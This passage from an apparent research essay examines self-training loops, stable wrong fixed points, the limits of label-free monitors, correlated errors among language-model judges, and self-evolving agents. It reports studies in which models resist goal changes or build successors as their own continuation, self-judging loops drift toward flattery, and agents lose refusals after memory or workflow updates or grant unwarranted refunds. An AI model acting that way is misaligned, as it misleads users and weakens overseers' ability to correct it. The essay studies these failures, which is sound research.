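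But the loss depends only on confidence and class totals, not on whether each photograph gets the right label. It is zero for *any* fully confident labelling whose totals match the reference. A classifier that swaps equal numbers of wolves and huskies has the same totals as a correct one, so the second term is the same for both.

The reference comes from the model. Before adapting the model, CAMA uses it to rank the classes for each photograph in the first few batches. It gives the ranked classes weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and averages them over the photographs. It then moves the result somewhat closer to an even split. Using rankings reduces the effect of overconfidence, but the reference keeps the classes in the order the model initially preferred.

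This procedure can even create mistakes. Suppose a camera films only cats, and the model correctly ranks "cat" first in every frame. With three classes, the weights are 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, so the reference gives "cat" a share of at most 0.55. The loss is lowest when the model confidently labels at least 45% of the frames "wolf" or "husky". Whether training gets there depends on λ and on how easily the model can tell the frames apart.

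### Two versions of each prediction

*ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) avoids assumptions about class totals by computing two predictions for each image. The first is the model's ordinary prediction, which the update treats as a fixed target. The second is made by passing the same features through an extra layer before the classifier. The loss is the entropy of the second prediction plus a penalty for its distance from the first.

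The additional layer is very simple, so it quickly learns crude ways of lowering entropy, such as favouring one class for every image. This moves the second prediction away from the first and raises the penalty, which restrains the whole model. The researchers prove, under their assumptions, that the two predictions converge while the entropy stays above some positive value.

That protection depends on the path training takes. If both predictions confidently gave the same class for every image, the entropy and the penalty would be close to zero, so the loss alone doesn't exclude collapse.

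The penalty also protects mistakes. It compares two of the model's own predictions, so the method strongly resists a sudden correction but allows a little more confidence in an error. Suppose that the ordinary prediction for a wolf in a meadow is 0.90 "husky" and 0.10 "wolf". If the second prediction moves from there to 0.98 "husky", its entropy falls by 0.23 and the penalty rises by 0.14, so the loss improves. If it moves to 0.90 "wolf" instead, the entropy does not change and the penalty rises by 3.5.

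Chen and colleagues nevertheless report that ZeroSiam adapts reliably even with incorrect pseudo-labels, and that it improves accuracy when there is no collapse to prevent. This is possible because the ordinary prediction changes as the model adapts, and better features learned from other images may eventually correct the prediction for the wolf. The correction would have to come from those images because the loss for the wolf itself favours "husky".

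### Labels fixed in advance

The language model that ended up answering "1" to everything could earn a full reward because its own latest answers supplied the labels. In another run, Shafayat and colleagues prevented this by taking majority votes from the original model and using the winning answers as fixed labels throughout training. Training was much more stable, and performance was comparable to that with new votes at every step.

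The stored answers differ from question to question, so a model that always answers "1" gets almost no reward. But storing the answers also makes wrong labels permanent. In the counting problem, 72 initially wins about 30% of votes with 64 samples, so repeated voting gives it some chance of overtaking 36 early on. If the label is instead stored after a single vote and 36 wins that vote, every later update rewards 36.

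A model that matches every stored label has the same accuracy on the training questions as the original model's vote. It can still improve on other questions, because unrelated label errors largely cancel out in a large batch. Wilson and colleagues found that the stored labels lose some value as the model changes.

Choosing easier questions has a similar limitation. Shafayat and colleagues delayed collapse by training on the third of the questions where the original model's samples agreed most. This selection doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it also keeps any question the model consistently gets wrong.

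### Real data in the mix

The most common remedy for models that learn from generated text is to keep real text in the training data, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues did in the experiments mentioned earlier. A short calculation shows what happens to a mistake when each generation adds its output to the original data.

Suppose that the original data contain 1,000 statements about some question, of which 40% are wrong. Each generation learns the current frequencies perfectly and adds 1,000 statements of its own. If new statements replaced the old ones, chance would eventually make them all identical. With accumulation, each batch is a smaller part of the total than the one before, so its sampling error matters less. The variance of the final share of wrong statements is at most

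(1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) · 0.4 · 0.6 / 1,000.

The sum in brackets is about 0.645, which gives a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. The share of wrong statements therefore stays close to 40% however long the process continues, so accumulation preserves errors in the original data as effectively as facts.

If the leading answer is wrong and each generation favours it, the error grows. Suppose that 40% of the original data give the answer 36 and 35% give 72, and that each generation adds an amount of data equal to the original set, all giving the leading answer. After nine generations, the original data are a tenth of the total, and the share of 72 has fallen to 3.5%. After 99 generations, it is 0.35%. Reserving a tenth of every training set for original data would keep the share of 72 at 3.5%, but 36 would still lead by a wide margin.

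Fresh and accurate data are different because they can contradict the model. In Le's experiment with invented people who moved between cities, models gave far fewer outdated addresses when all the text was fresh. Real data can therefore correct a mistake to the extent that they contain the right answer.

### What an external signal adds

Suppose a classifier already swaps wolves and huskies when self-training begins, and its collection contains equal numbers of cats, wolves and huskies. The table compares how each remedy and an external signal act on three possible later states.

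| Remedy | Every photograph "cat" | Wolves and huskies swapped | Every label correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration towards an even split | Reduces confidence | Reduces confidence | Reduces confidence |
| Reset to the starting weights | Restores the swap | Restores the swap | Restores the swap |
| Penalty for uneven class totals | Large penalty | No penalty | No penalty |
| Labels stored at the start | One third match | All match | One third match |
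| True labels | One third match | One third match | All match |

Only the true labels favour the correct classifier over the swapped one. Stored labels actually favour the swap.

The agreement reward shows how an external signal can reverse the order of two answers. Suppose that a checker adds a bonus s to the reward of every correct answer. The logarithm of the ratio between the correct answer's probability and the wrong one's then changes at the rate

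p(correct) − p(wrong) + s.

Without the bonus s, whichever answer leads pulls further ahead. Adding s makes the correct answer gain whenever s is larger than the wrong answer's lead. The wrong answer, 36, initially leads the correct answer, 72, by 0.05, so a bonus of 0.06 is enough. Once 36 has reached 0.97 and 72 has fallen to 0.01, the bonus must exceed 0.96.

The checker can replace the agreement reward on just some of the steps, chosen at random. The correct answer then gains on average if the fraction of steps checked is above lead/(1 + lead). This threshold is about 5% at the start and 49% at the later stage, so less checking is enough early on, as with exploration.

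At the later stage, more than half of all groups of 64 samples would contain no correct answer for the checker to reward. Exploration helps by keeping the correct answer common enough to find, which is why Hwang and Hwang plan to combine it with signals such as verifiers. The calculation covers a single question and assumes a perfect checker, so it is better for showing how exploration and checking work together than for predicting how many checks a real model would need.

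Experiments suggest that a small external signal can prevent a breakdown. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of their training problems, about 174, and used the correct answers to decide when to stop training. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all the other test sets, so the resulting model was close to its best on each. Shumailov and colleagues kept a random tenth of the original text in every generation, which had a similar stabilizing effect.

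Neither result shows that so little external signal is enough to correct a consistent mistake. Early stopping preserves a model at its best average accuracy, along with its wrong answers. To correct them, the external signal must cover the cases the model gets wrong. If the errors share a cause, such as a reliance on snow, a few well-chosen labels may correct the model's answers on thousands of photographs. If the errors are unrelated, each may need its own check.

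Labeling a random sample can easily miss a rare error. If photographs of wolves in meadows make up 1% of a collection, a random sample of 174 contains fewer than two of them on average and has a 17% chance of containing none.

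## Why a wrong but consistent state is hard to detect

Correct labels are scarce in self-referential learning, so operators mostly rely on monitors that don't use labels. These monitors can detect degenerate collapse fairly well, but they have a more basic difficulty detecting stable wrong fixed points.

### Two worlds with the same readings

Suppose the classifier that sorts cats, wolves and huskies has settled on confident, varied labels.

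1. A label-free monitor computes its reading from the photographs and the classifier's outputs. It may also use the classifier's confidence or a log of earlier outputs.
2. In one possible world, the animals that the classifier calls wolves are wolves, and those it calls huskies are huskies. In another, it has the two the wrong way round. The photographs and outputs are the same in both worlds.
3. The monitor therefore gives the same reading in both.
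4. The classifier is always right in the first world but right only about the cats in the second. Any alarm that goes off in the second world also goes off in the first, so the monitor can't catch the bad classifier without also condemning the good one.

Only an external signal can show which world is real. In this simple case, one correctly labelled wolf would be enough.

This argument usually doesn't apply to degenerate collapse, because operators know enough in advance to rule out a constant output being right. For instance, they know that the zoo keeps all three species, that competition problems don't all have the answer "1", and that ordinary prose doesn't repeat one phrase for pages.

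Without such knowledge, they can mistake skewed data for collapse. This mistake did little harm in the experiments in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), where lowering the reset threshold caused more unnecessary resets but still improved performance.

Operators could catch the swapped classifier from its class totals if they knew that the zoo kept twice as many wolves as huskies. If the numbers were equal, they would need to know which animals are which, and they lack the labels that would tell them. Even recorded outcomes don't always help. The records of the hospital that withheld treatment after a poor forecast look the same whether or not the treatment works.

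### What unlabelled data can't settle

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this argument. Suppose someone knows the full distribution of labelled training data, p_s(x, y), and the full distribution of new inputs, p_t(x). They can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new inputs only if this knowledge, together with any assumptions they make, determines the correct labelling rule, p_t(y|x).

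The proof starts with two labelling rules that both fit everything known. It then constructs a classifier that, wherever the rules differ, predicts the class that is less probable under the first rule than under the second. This classifier makes more errors if the first rule is true, but the available data cannot show which one is true. Estimating accuracy is therefore, in general, as hard as finding the best classifier.

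An invented example shows how much can depend on an assumption. A classifier labels snowy photographs "wolf" and grassy ones "husky". Its training photographs showed equal numbers of each animal, with 90% of the wolves and 40% of the huskies in snow. This means 65% of the photographs were snowy and the classifier was right 75% of the time. In a new, unlabelled collection, 80% of the photographs are snowy.

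- If there is simply more snow, and a snowy photograph is as likely to show a wolf as before, the accuracy is now about 73%.
- If there are simply more wolves, and each animal appears in snow as often as before, the accuracy is 84%.

Both assumptions, known as covariate shift and label shift, are common in machine learning. The unlabelled photographs fit both equally well. Garg and colleagues conclude that no method of estimating accuracy can work for every kind of change in the data.

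### What the usual measurements show

Someone running a self-training loop would probably watch several measurements. The table compares their typical values in the two failures and in a correct model.

| Measurement | Degenerate collapse | Stable wrong fixed point | Correct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Usually high | High | High |
| Agreement among samples | High | High | High |
| Entropy of individual predictions | Usually low, but high in incoherent text | Low | Low |
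| Histogram of classes or final answers | One class or answer dominates | Normal | Normal |
| Perplexity on real text | High | Nearly normal | Normal |
| Average benchmark score | Near chance on the affected tasks | Depends on how many questions are affected | High |

The first three measurements are misleading on their own, because both failures can look like success. The histogram and perplexity can reveal collapse, although perplexity may change only after the predictions have lost variety.

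Perplexity hardly changes when a model gets a few facts wrong. Suppose one token in every thousand states a fact, and the model's probability of the correct token falls from 0.9 to 0.01 for those tokens. The average loss rises by log(90)/1,000, or 0.0045, which raises a perplexity of 30.0 to about 30.1. The model now gets nearly all of these facts wrong, but the increase in perplexity is probably smaller than the ordinary variation between training runs.

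A benchmark needs labeled answers, but its score can still hide a wrong fixed point because it averages over questions. When He and colleagues trained a model to give wrong answers to 32 problems, its scores on separate competitions improved.

Many error detectors rely on agreement among a model's samples. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested such detectors on four language models that answered trivia and science questions. It separated errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples from errors that varied. The scores below give the chance that a detector rates a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so guessing scores 0.5.

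| Detector | Errors that varied | Errors repeated in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the meanings across samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| The model's own verdict on its answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the model's internal activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

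The result in the first row is partly true by definition, because a detector that looks for disagreement can't find any in errors that never vary. The other rows are more informative. Every detector did worse on repeated errors, including the probes, which were trained on labelled answers. Larger models made fewer varying errors, but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more.

These models weren't training on their own outputs. Majority-vote training makes a model's answers more consistent, so it should turn many of the varying errors into repeated ones and make them harder to detect.

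### Whether a second model helps

The argument about the two worlds also applies to a second model, since it gives the same answers to the same photographs in both. Its agreement with the first model is evidence that the first is right only if its answers have been connected to the truth, such as by training on other correct labels, and if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. The average was 60% among 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even from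 different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA, which compares the agreement between two models with what their accuracies alone would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent and spread their errors evenly across the three wrong options, they would agree on 0.7 · 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.3/3 = 52% of questions. If they actually agree on 76%, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option, so it also reflects differences in confidence.

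Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that CAPA was higher among more capable ones. They also asked nine models to judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct solutions. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. One Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although they had scored 41% and 51% on the multiple-choice version.

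Both studies use random errors as a baseline, which may exaggerate how much the models have in common, because some wrong options attract almost everyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adjusts for this by estimating how attractive each question's wrong answers are to other models. The adjustment matters more for explaining why models agree than for monitoring, because a second model that gives the same wrong answer fails as a check, whatever the reason. The measures also describe how similar the models' mistakes are, not how many they share, so two highly accurate models may still share fewer mistakes than two less accurate ones.

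Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. This value can never exceed 1/ρ, however many judges join. Three recent studies give values for it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested panels of language-model judges, while *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates.

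| Study | Number of judgements | Error correlation | Worth in independent judgements | Upper limit, 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 30 | 0.59 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the answer keys, which would make several correct models appear wrong on the same items. But all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test.

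The average correlation can also understate this risk. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models all failed on the same 3% or so of questions, far more than a standard statistical model predicted from their pairwise correlations. The estimate is rough because it rests on 16 such questions in one test and 6 in another.

These correlations can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but no one could tell which one from the votes alone.

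Forecasting shows a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is inevitable for both models and people because surprising events catch out every forecaster.

The best evidence in favour of a second model comes from Tan and colleagues. Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error in every sample. The 60% agreement that Kim and colleagues found is not directly comparable, because they counted only questions that both models got wrong, and the models chose from a few fixed options. Tan and colleagues also counted questions that the second model answered correctly, and their models wrote their own answers. The 9.6% figure is more relevant for catching the first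 model's errors, though it comes from a single pair in which the second model was much larger.

Checks that work in different ways can also miss different errors. *Theoria* (2026) compared a verifier that checks a solution one rewriting step at a time with two that judge it as a whole. At least one of the three made an error on 15 problems, but all three failed on only 2 of them. The benefit is smaller when the checks are more alike. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate programming tasks into formal specifications. Among pairs of specifications that were both wrong, using two formal languages instead of one lowered the rate of identical errors from 25% to 22% on one benchmark and from 10% to 6% on another.

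A second copy of the same model is a weaker check than a different model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two Qwen judges that differed only in their random training seed, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. A check may also weaken during training if the second model learns from the first. Yang and colleagues warn that models and their evaluators can adapt to one another while performance on independent tests stagnates or declines.

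### Which failures remain after monitoring

When a monitor catches one kind of failure more often than another, the kind it catches less often makes up a larger share of the failures that remain. In an invented example, 30 training loops have collapsed and 10 have reached a stable but wrong state. A monitor that catches 95% of the collapsed loops and 10% of the stable but wrong ones misses, on average, 1.5 of the former and 9 of the latter. Stable but wrong loops therefore rise from 25% of all failures to about 86% of the undetected ones.

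| | Before monitoring | Caught | Expected to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | 30 | 28.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong but stable | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 40 | 29.5 | 10.5 |

Stable wrong states were a quarter of the failures before monitoring but are 86% of those that remain after it (9 of 10.5). If detection of collapse improved to 99%, that share would rise to 97%.

The monitor is still useful. If there are also 60 healthy loops and the monitor raises no false alarms, a loop that passes the check has a 15% chance of having failed, down from 40% before the check. Passing is good evidence that a loop has not collapsed, but it slightly raises the chance that the loop is in a stable wrong state, from 10% to 13%, because the monitor removes many collapsed loops and hardly any wrong but stable ones.

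The same selection can happen without a formal monitor. If a team tries many training settings and keeps the ones whose outputs look healthy, it will discard collapsed models much more reliably than consistently wrong ones.

### When label-free signals work

Label-free monitoring can still help. Garg and colleagues' proof applies when no assumptions are made, and in practice some assumptions hold well enough to be useful.

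One such assumption is that confidence tracks correctness in the same way on old and new data. Garg and colleagues use it in a method called Average Thresholded Confidence. They choose a confidence threshold on labelled data so that the share of predictions below it equals the error rate. They then estimate the error rate on new data as the share of predictions that fall below the threshold. For new versions of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the estimates were off by an average of only 0.8 percentage points. When the new images showed unfamiliar subtypes of familiar classes, the estimates were off by an average of 6.6 to 18.3 points, depending on the dataset.

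The method assumes a fixed classifier, and self-training can easily break the link between confidence and accuracy that it relies on. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 20%, and 20% of its predictions have a confidence below 0.7. If entropy minimization later raises the confidence of every prediction above 0.7, the estimated error falls to zero, even if no label has improved.

*AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) estimates the error rate of a classifier that keeps adapting. It compares the classifier's predictions with those it makes when random parts of the network are switched off. The rate of disagreement equals the error rate if the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy and the altered versions behave like independently trained classifiers.

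Lee and colleagues knew that the first condition fails during collapse, when confidence rises as accuracy falls. They therefore multiply the disagreement rate by

(E_avg / E_max)⁻³,

where E_avg is the entropy of the average prediction over a batch and E_max is its largest possible value. For three classes and an average prediction of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, this factor is about 940. A disagreement rate of 0.1% then becomes an estimated error of 94%, a loud alarm. For a classifier that swaps equal numbers of wolves and huskies, the factor is 1, so the same disagreement rate gives an estimated error of 0.1%. The true error is 67%.

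The method worked well on standard benchmarks, where it was off by an average of 5 to 10 percentage points across six ways of adapting a classifier. But its correction relies on skewed predictions, which are a sign of collapse.

A record of the model's earlier answers can provide more information, and Joo and Klabjan propose using votes over time. For this to work, the errors must be independent, the correct label for a given image must not change between the old and new data, and the confident predictions for that image must be right more than half the time on average. A higher confidence threshold can make the last condition easier to meet, though it leaves fewer votes, but it doesn't help with a wolf that the model has confidently called "husky" since the first round.

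A log of changes to a model's answers is more useful alongside a single accuracy measurement made with correct labels. Suppose a model answered 80% of a set of questions correctly when self-training began and has since changed 5% of its answers. Each change can add or remove at most one correct answer, so its accuracy must now be between 75% and 85%. If it has changed 40% of its answers, the range is 40% to 100%, and narrowing it requires new labels or a further assumption.

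## Mistaken values in systems that update themselves

A self-training loop can settle on mistaken values as well as mistaken answers. A system's values here are whatever its choices consistently favour, such as patients' recovery or a hospital's budget, whether or not it has feelings. Stable wrong states arguably matter more than collapse for alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people intend. Operators replace a collapsed model because it is useless, but a model with mistaken values can remain competent, so they keep using it and may build the next version from it.

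The strength of this case depends on how fast each failure does harm. When Nielen and colleagues adapted a network to tissue images from hospital 5, it stopped reporting tumours, although half of the images contained one. In a working clinic, that network would miss about 500 tumours in every 1,000 images. A network that consistently missed one uncommon type, 2% of the tumours, would miss about 10. The consistent error would have to last 50 times as long to do the same damage. That could easily happen if staff noticed the collapse within a day and the missed type only after months. But a day of collapse is enough to hurt many patients, and a system that acts without human review could do irreversible harm in that time.

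Stable errors also have more chances to spread, because operators build on models that pass their tests. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes how a fault can reach successor models through generated training data or through merging with other models. By then, its effects may have spread across many parameters and several training stages, which makes the source hard to trace. A repair may damage useful abilities or leave part of the fault in place. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that existing defenses against harmful fine-tuning assume one round of training on a fixed dataset, so they give only temporary protection when a model keeps generating new training data.

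### Why evidence doesn't correct a mistaken goal

Suppose a program schedules hospital discharges. Its designers wanted it to help as many patients as possible recover, but training left it with the goal of freeing beds. It also wrongly predicts that early discharge is harmless. Readmissions will contradict that prediction, and correcting it will serve the program's goal, since readmitted patients take up beds. But nothing in the records contradicts the goal itself, because they show what happens when the hospital frees more beds, not whether that is what the hospital should care about.

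Now suppose the program can choose its own successor and predicts the following results.

| Successor's goal | Patients who recover | Beds freed |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 90 of 100 | 20 |
| Free beds | 60 of 100 | 50 |

A program whose goal is recovery and one whose goal is free beds can agree on every number in this table and still choose different successors, because each judges the successors by its present goal and picks the one that shares it. Both goals are therefore fixed points, and a more accurate forecast would not switch a program from one goal to the other.

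Eliezer Yudkowsky named this property in a 2016 wiki entry, *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*. A self-modifying AI has a reflectively consistent degree of freedom if some property of it could take several forms, and an AI with any one of them would, other things equal, choose to keep it. His example is Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he can foresee the killings and objects to them now. An AI that wanted only paperclips would refuse to stop wanting them for the same reason.

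Yudkowsky expects a self-improving AI to overcome ordinary faults, such as trouble understanding general relativity or losing to people at poker, as its general ability grows, even if nobody works on them specifically. He doesn't expect the same for faults in its goals, prior probabilities or decision rules. The case of priors resembles the chain of learners that Griffiths and Kalish studied, in which a shared prior reproduced itself however the chain began.

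Some false beliefs, like mistaken values, can survive indefinitely. One example is the hospital that never tried a treatment because it thought it useless. An experiment could correct that belief, but no experiment on patients could correct the bed-freeing program's goal. The exception is a goal that refers to somebody else's wishes, because evidence about those wishes then bears on what the program should do.

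The argument for goal preservation also assumes an agent that has a definite goal, foresees the effects of changing it and controls the change. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), formal results on goal preservation hold under certain conditions and for idealized agents. It is an open question whether language-model systems would preserve their goals over long sequences of updates. In ordinary training, an optimizer changes the model's parameters regardless of its preferences. The argument is stronger when the model judges its own answers, writes its own training data or designs its successor.

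Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested how models respond to proposals to change them. They fine-tuned five open-weight models on statements about what the word "I" refers to. Separate versions of each model learned that "I" referred to their goal, their preferences, their parameters, their running process or their model family. The 1,200 training dialogues for each version contained no statements of preference and no recommended actions.

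The models then considered written proposals to replace or end one of these things. Those that identified with their goal rejected a new goal 8 percentage points more often than the original models, and those that identified with their preferences rejected new preferences 24 points more often. But the models that identified with their goal agreed 95% of the time to be shut down, have their parameters deleted and have their work given to an identical copy, compared with 47% for the original models. Hao and Ho also report that models with control over a successor tended to build it as their own continuation.

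These results show that training can produce resistance to a change of goals without being designed to do so. The 8-point effect is small, however, and it comes from choices in written scenarios after training meant to install a particular self-image. The goals were also not mistaken, and it remains unclear whether models in ordinary use have such resistance.

### When a model judges its own answers

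Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, relies heavily on a model's own judgements to train it. The model writes an answer, criticizes it according to a written principle and rewrites it, and is then trained on the new version. Next, it compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices train a reward model for reinforcement learning. In the original version, people wrote the principles and still compared answers for helpfulness, while the model compared them for harmlessness.

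*Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a 2024 paper by researchers at Meta and New York University, describes a model that answers each prompt several times, scores its own answers out of five and trains to prefer the best-scoring answer to the worst. The trained model then writes and scores the answers for the next round, so a change in its judgement affects all later training.

Such a loop differs from majority voting because a rare kind of answer can win. Suppose a model gives flattering answers 30% of the time and candid ones 70%, and scores them 0.8 and 0.6. By the update rule from the section on confident wrong answers, each full step multiplies the odds of flattery by

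exp((0.8 − 0.6)/β).

If β is 0.1, this factor is about 7.4, and the share of flattering answers rises from 30% to 76% after one step and 96% after two. If the scores were reversed, the share would fall to 5% after one step. The model's average score rises in both cases, so a rising score is not evidence that the judge has good values.

The example keeps the judge fixed. When the same parameters write and judge answers, training on flattering answers could strengthen or weaken the judge's preference for them, and the outcome depends on which happens. Written principles add some stability because their wording stays the same when the model changes, but the model's interpretation of them can still shift. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* treats this circularity as the core weakness of agents that reward themselves.

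Current practice mixes self-judgement with other signals. Yang and colleagues, in their survey of reward methods, describe reward models, language-model judges and *rubrics*, which are lists of criteria for marking an answer. These make it possible to train on tasks such as creative writing, where no program can check the result, but their scores are still proxies for what people want.

Yang and colleagues arrange training methods on a five-level ladder according to what people still have to supply:

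- At L0, people judge individual answers.
- At L1, people's judgements go into a reusable evaluator.
- At L2, rewards no longer depend on human evaluation.
- At L3, the system also generates its own tasks and environments.
- At L4, the model, rewards, tasks and environments all develop together.

They describe the last level as an idealization. Even at that level, people may have supplied the original objectives, data and tools, so the levels show who does the ongoing training, not whether the system is well aligned.

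### Majority votes on harmful requests

In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) tested whether majority-vote training changes a model's safety. They used five small Qwen and Llama models and three sets of *jailbreak prompts*, which are harmful requests worded to get around a model's refusals. Training on competition mathematics alone changed the rate of harmful answers by at most 6 percentage points in 14 of 15 comparisons.

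The researchers then mixed jailbreak prompts into the mathematics questions and tested the models on new prompts of the same kind. Harmful answers became rarer in 13 of 15 comparisons. They became more common in one, where the share of prompts that Qwen2.5-1.5B answered harmfully rose from 82% before training to 94% afterwards.

Khattar and colleagues conclude that voting amplifies whichever behaviour already dominates, but two of their other results don't fit this conclusion well. On the same set of prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 74% to zero for Qwen2.5-0.5B and from 90% to 88% for Llama-3-8B.

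The paper's account of how the program counts votes suggests that the training is better described as favouring the most uniform behaviour, which for most of these models happened to be refusal. The program takes the end of each answer as its vote. Refusals tend to end in the same few words, while harmful answers end in many different ways. If 47 of 64 answers to a request are harmful and all end differently, while 17 refuse in identical words, refusal wins with 17 votes because each harmful ending gets only one.

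When Khattar and colleagues added 50 harmless instructions to the mathematics questions, the rate of harmful answers to one set of jailbreak prompts rose in all five models, by 2 to 16 points. The researchers suggest that rewarding the models for following ordinary instructions made them more compliant in general.

The rise from 82% to 94% looks like movement towards a stable wrong state. But the run lasted only 350 steps, and the researchers didn't test whether the model would stay in that state or return to it after a disturbance. Some runs moved towards degenerate collapse instead. When the training data included one set of jailbreak prompts, Llama-3.2-1B often gave 0 as the answer to mathematics questions, and its accuracy ended at 1.2%, compared with 10.8% after training on mathematics alone.

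### Agents that revise their own memory and tools

Other experiments study *agents*, systems in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for harmful side effects in agents that improve by changing their model, memory, tools or workflow.

One test used Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents coding tasks and then solves them. A program checks the solutions, so the reward for correct code is external, but the reward doesn't measure safety. The share of safe responses to harmful requests gradually fell over 200 training steps, with no sign that training had reached a fixed point. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

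An agent's behaviour can also change while its parameters stay the same. In one experiment, a coding agent summarized lessons from three rounds of software tasks and kept them in its memory. In another, a program searched for the arrangement of steps that solved the most coding problems. The table shows how each system then responded to requests for harmful code, with and without an added instruction to be more careful.

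| What changed | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | After, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful request succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful request succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The workflow shows how a search for competence can reduce safety. The best arrangement generated three solutions and combined them, which usually improves code. For harmful requests, it tended to select the most detailed solution, which was often the most harmful.

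The closest example of a mistaken value in these experiments is a customer-service agent that learned to give refunds too freely. It dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds and stored its actions with the ratings they received. Its behaviour on test requests stayed safe until round 60, then suddenly worsened. Shortly before, the agent had received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund and inferred that refunds lead to high ratings.

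The agent remained competent and its customers were pleased. Their ratings were an external signal, but they measured satisfaction rather than the company's interests. More refunds would produce more good ratings, so the loop could plausibly sustain itself. The experiment clearly shows the sudden change, but the 40 rounds that followed are too few to show that the new behaviour was stable.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that update themselves with otherwise identical agents that don't. The agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's emails, finances and health records. They first handled ordinary tasks that encouraged speed or completeness, and the self-updating agents could then revise their instructions, memory or tools. The researchers froze the self-updating agents before giving both kinds new tasks. One self-updating agent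 had written a tool that removed sensitive details only on request, instead of by default.

The self-updating agents completed 47.2% of 720 test tasks, compared with 35.7% for the other agents, but they failed the safety test on 43.9%. The other agents failed none, largely because the researchers had searched for tests that would separate the two kinds. Across all 3,435 attempts made during that search, the self-updating agents failed 32% of the time and the others 24%. The difference is still clear, but neither rate measures how often an agent would fail in normal use.

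The agents' safety failures increased along with their competence, a combination that could keep a faulty system in service. But the experiment can't show a stable wrong state, because the agents could no longer update themselves during the safety tests.

Values can also remain stable and good. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model drafted a prompt, tested it in conversations, and either adopted it or declared itself finished. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six models across 54 runs, and lasted through more than 100 revisions in the longest run. In 18 runs without an assigned goal, a search of 134 prompts found no language about domination, deception or seeking power.

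Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior. The models also judged their own progress poorly. When GPT-5.1 was asked to improve itself, its prompts grew from roughly 800 words to 2,400. In later blind comparisons of the answers, the same model preferred those from the older prompt 8 times and those from the newer one 3 times, with 7 comparisons undecided. GPT-4o had no consistent preference in any of 20 comparisons, although it had presented its revisions as improvements.

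### A basin that pulls errors back

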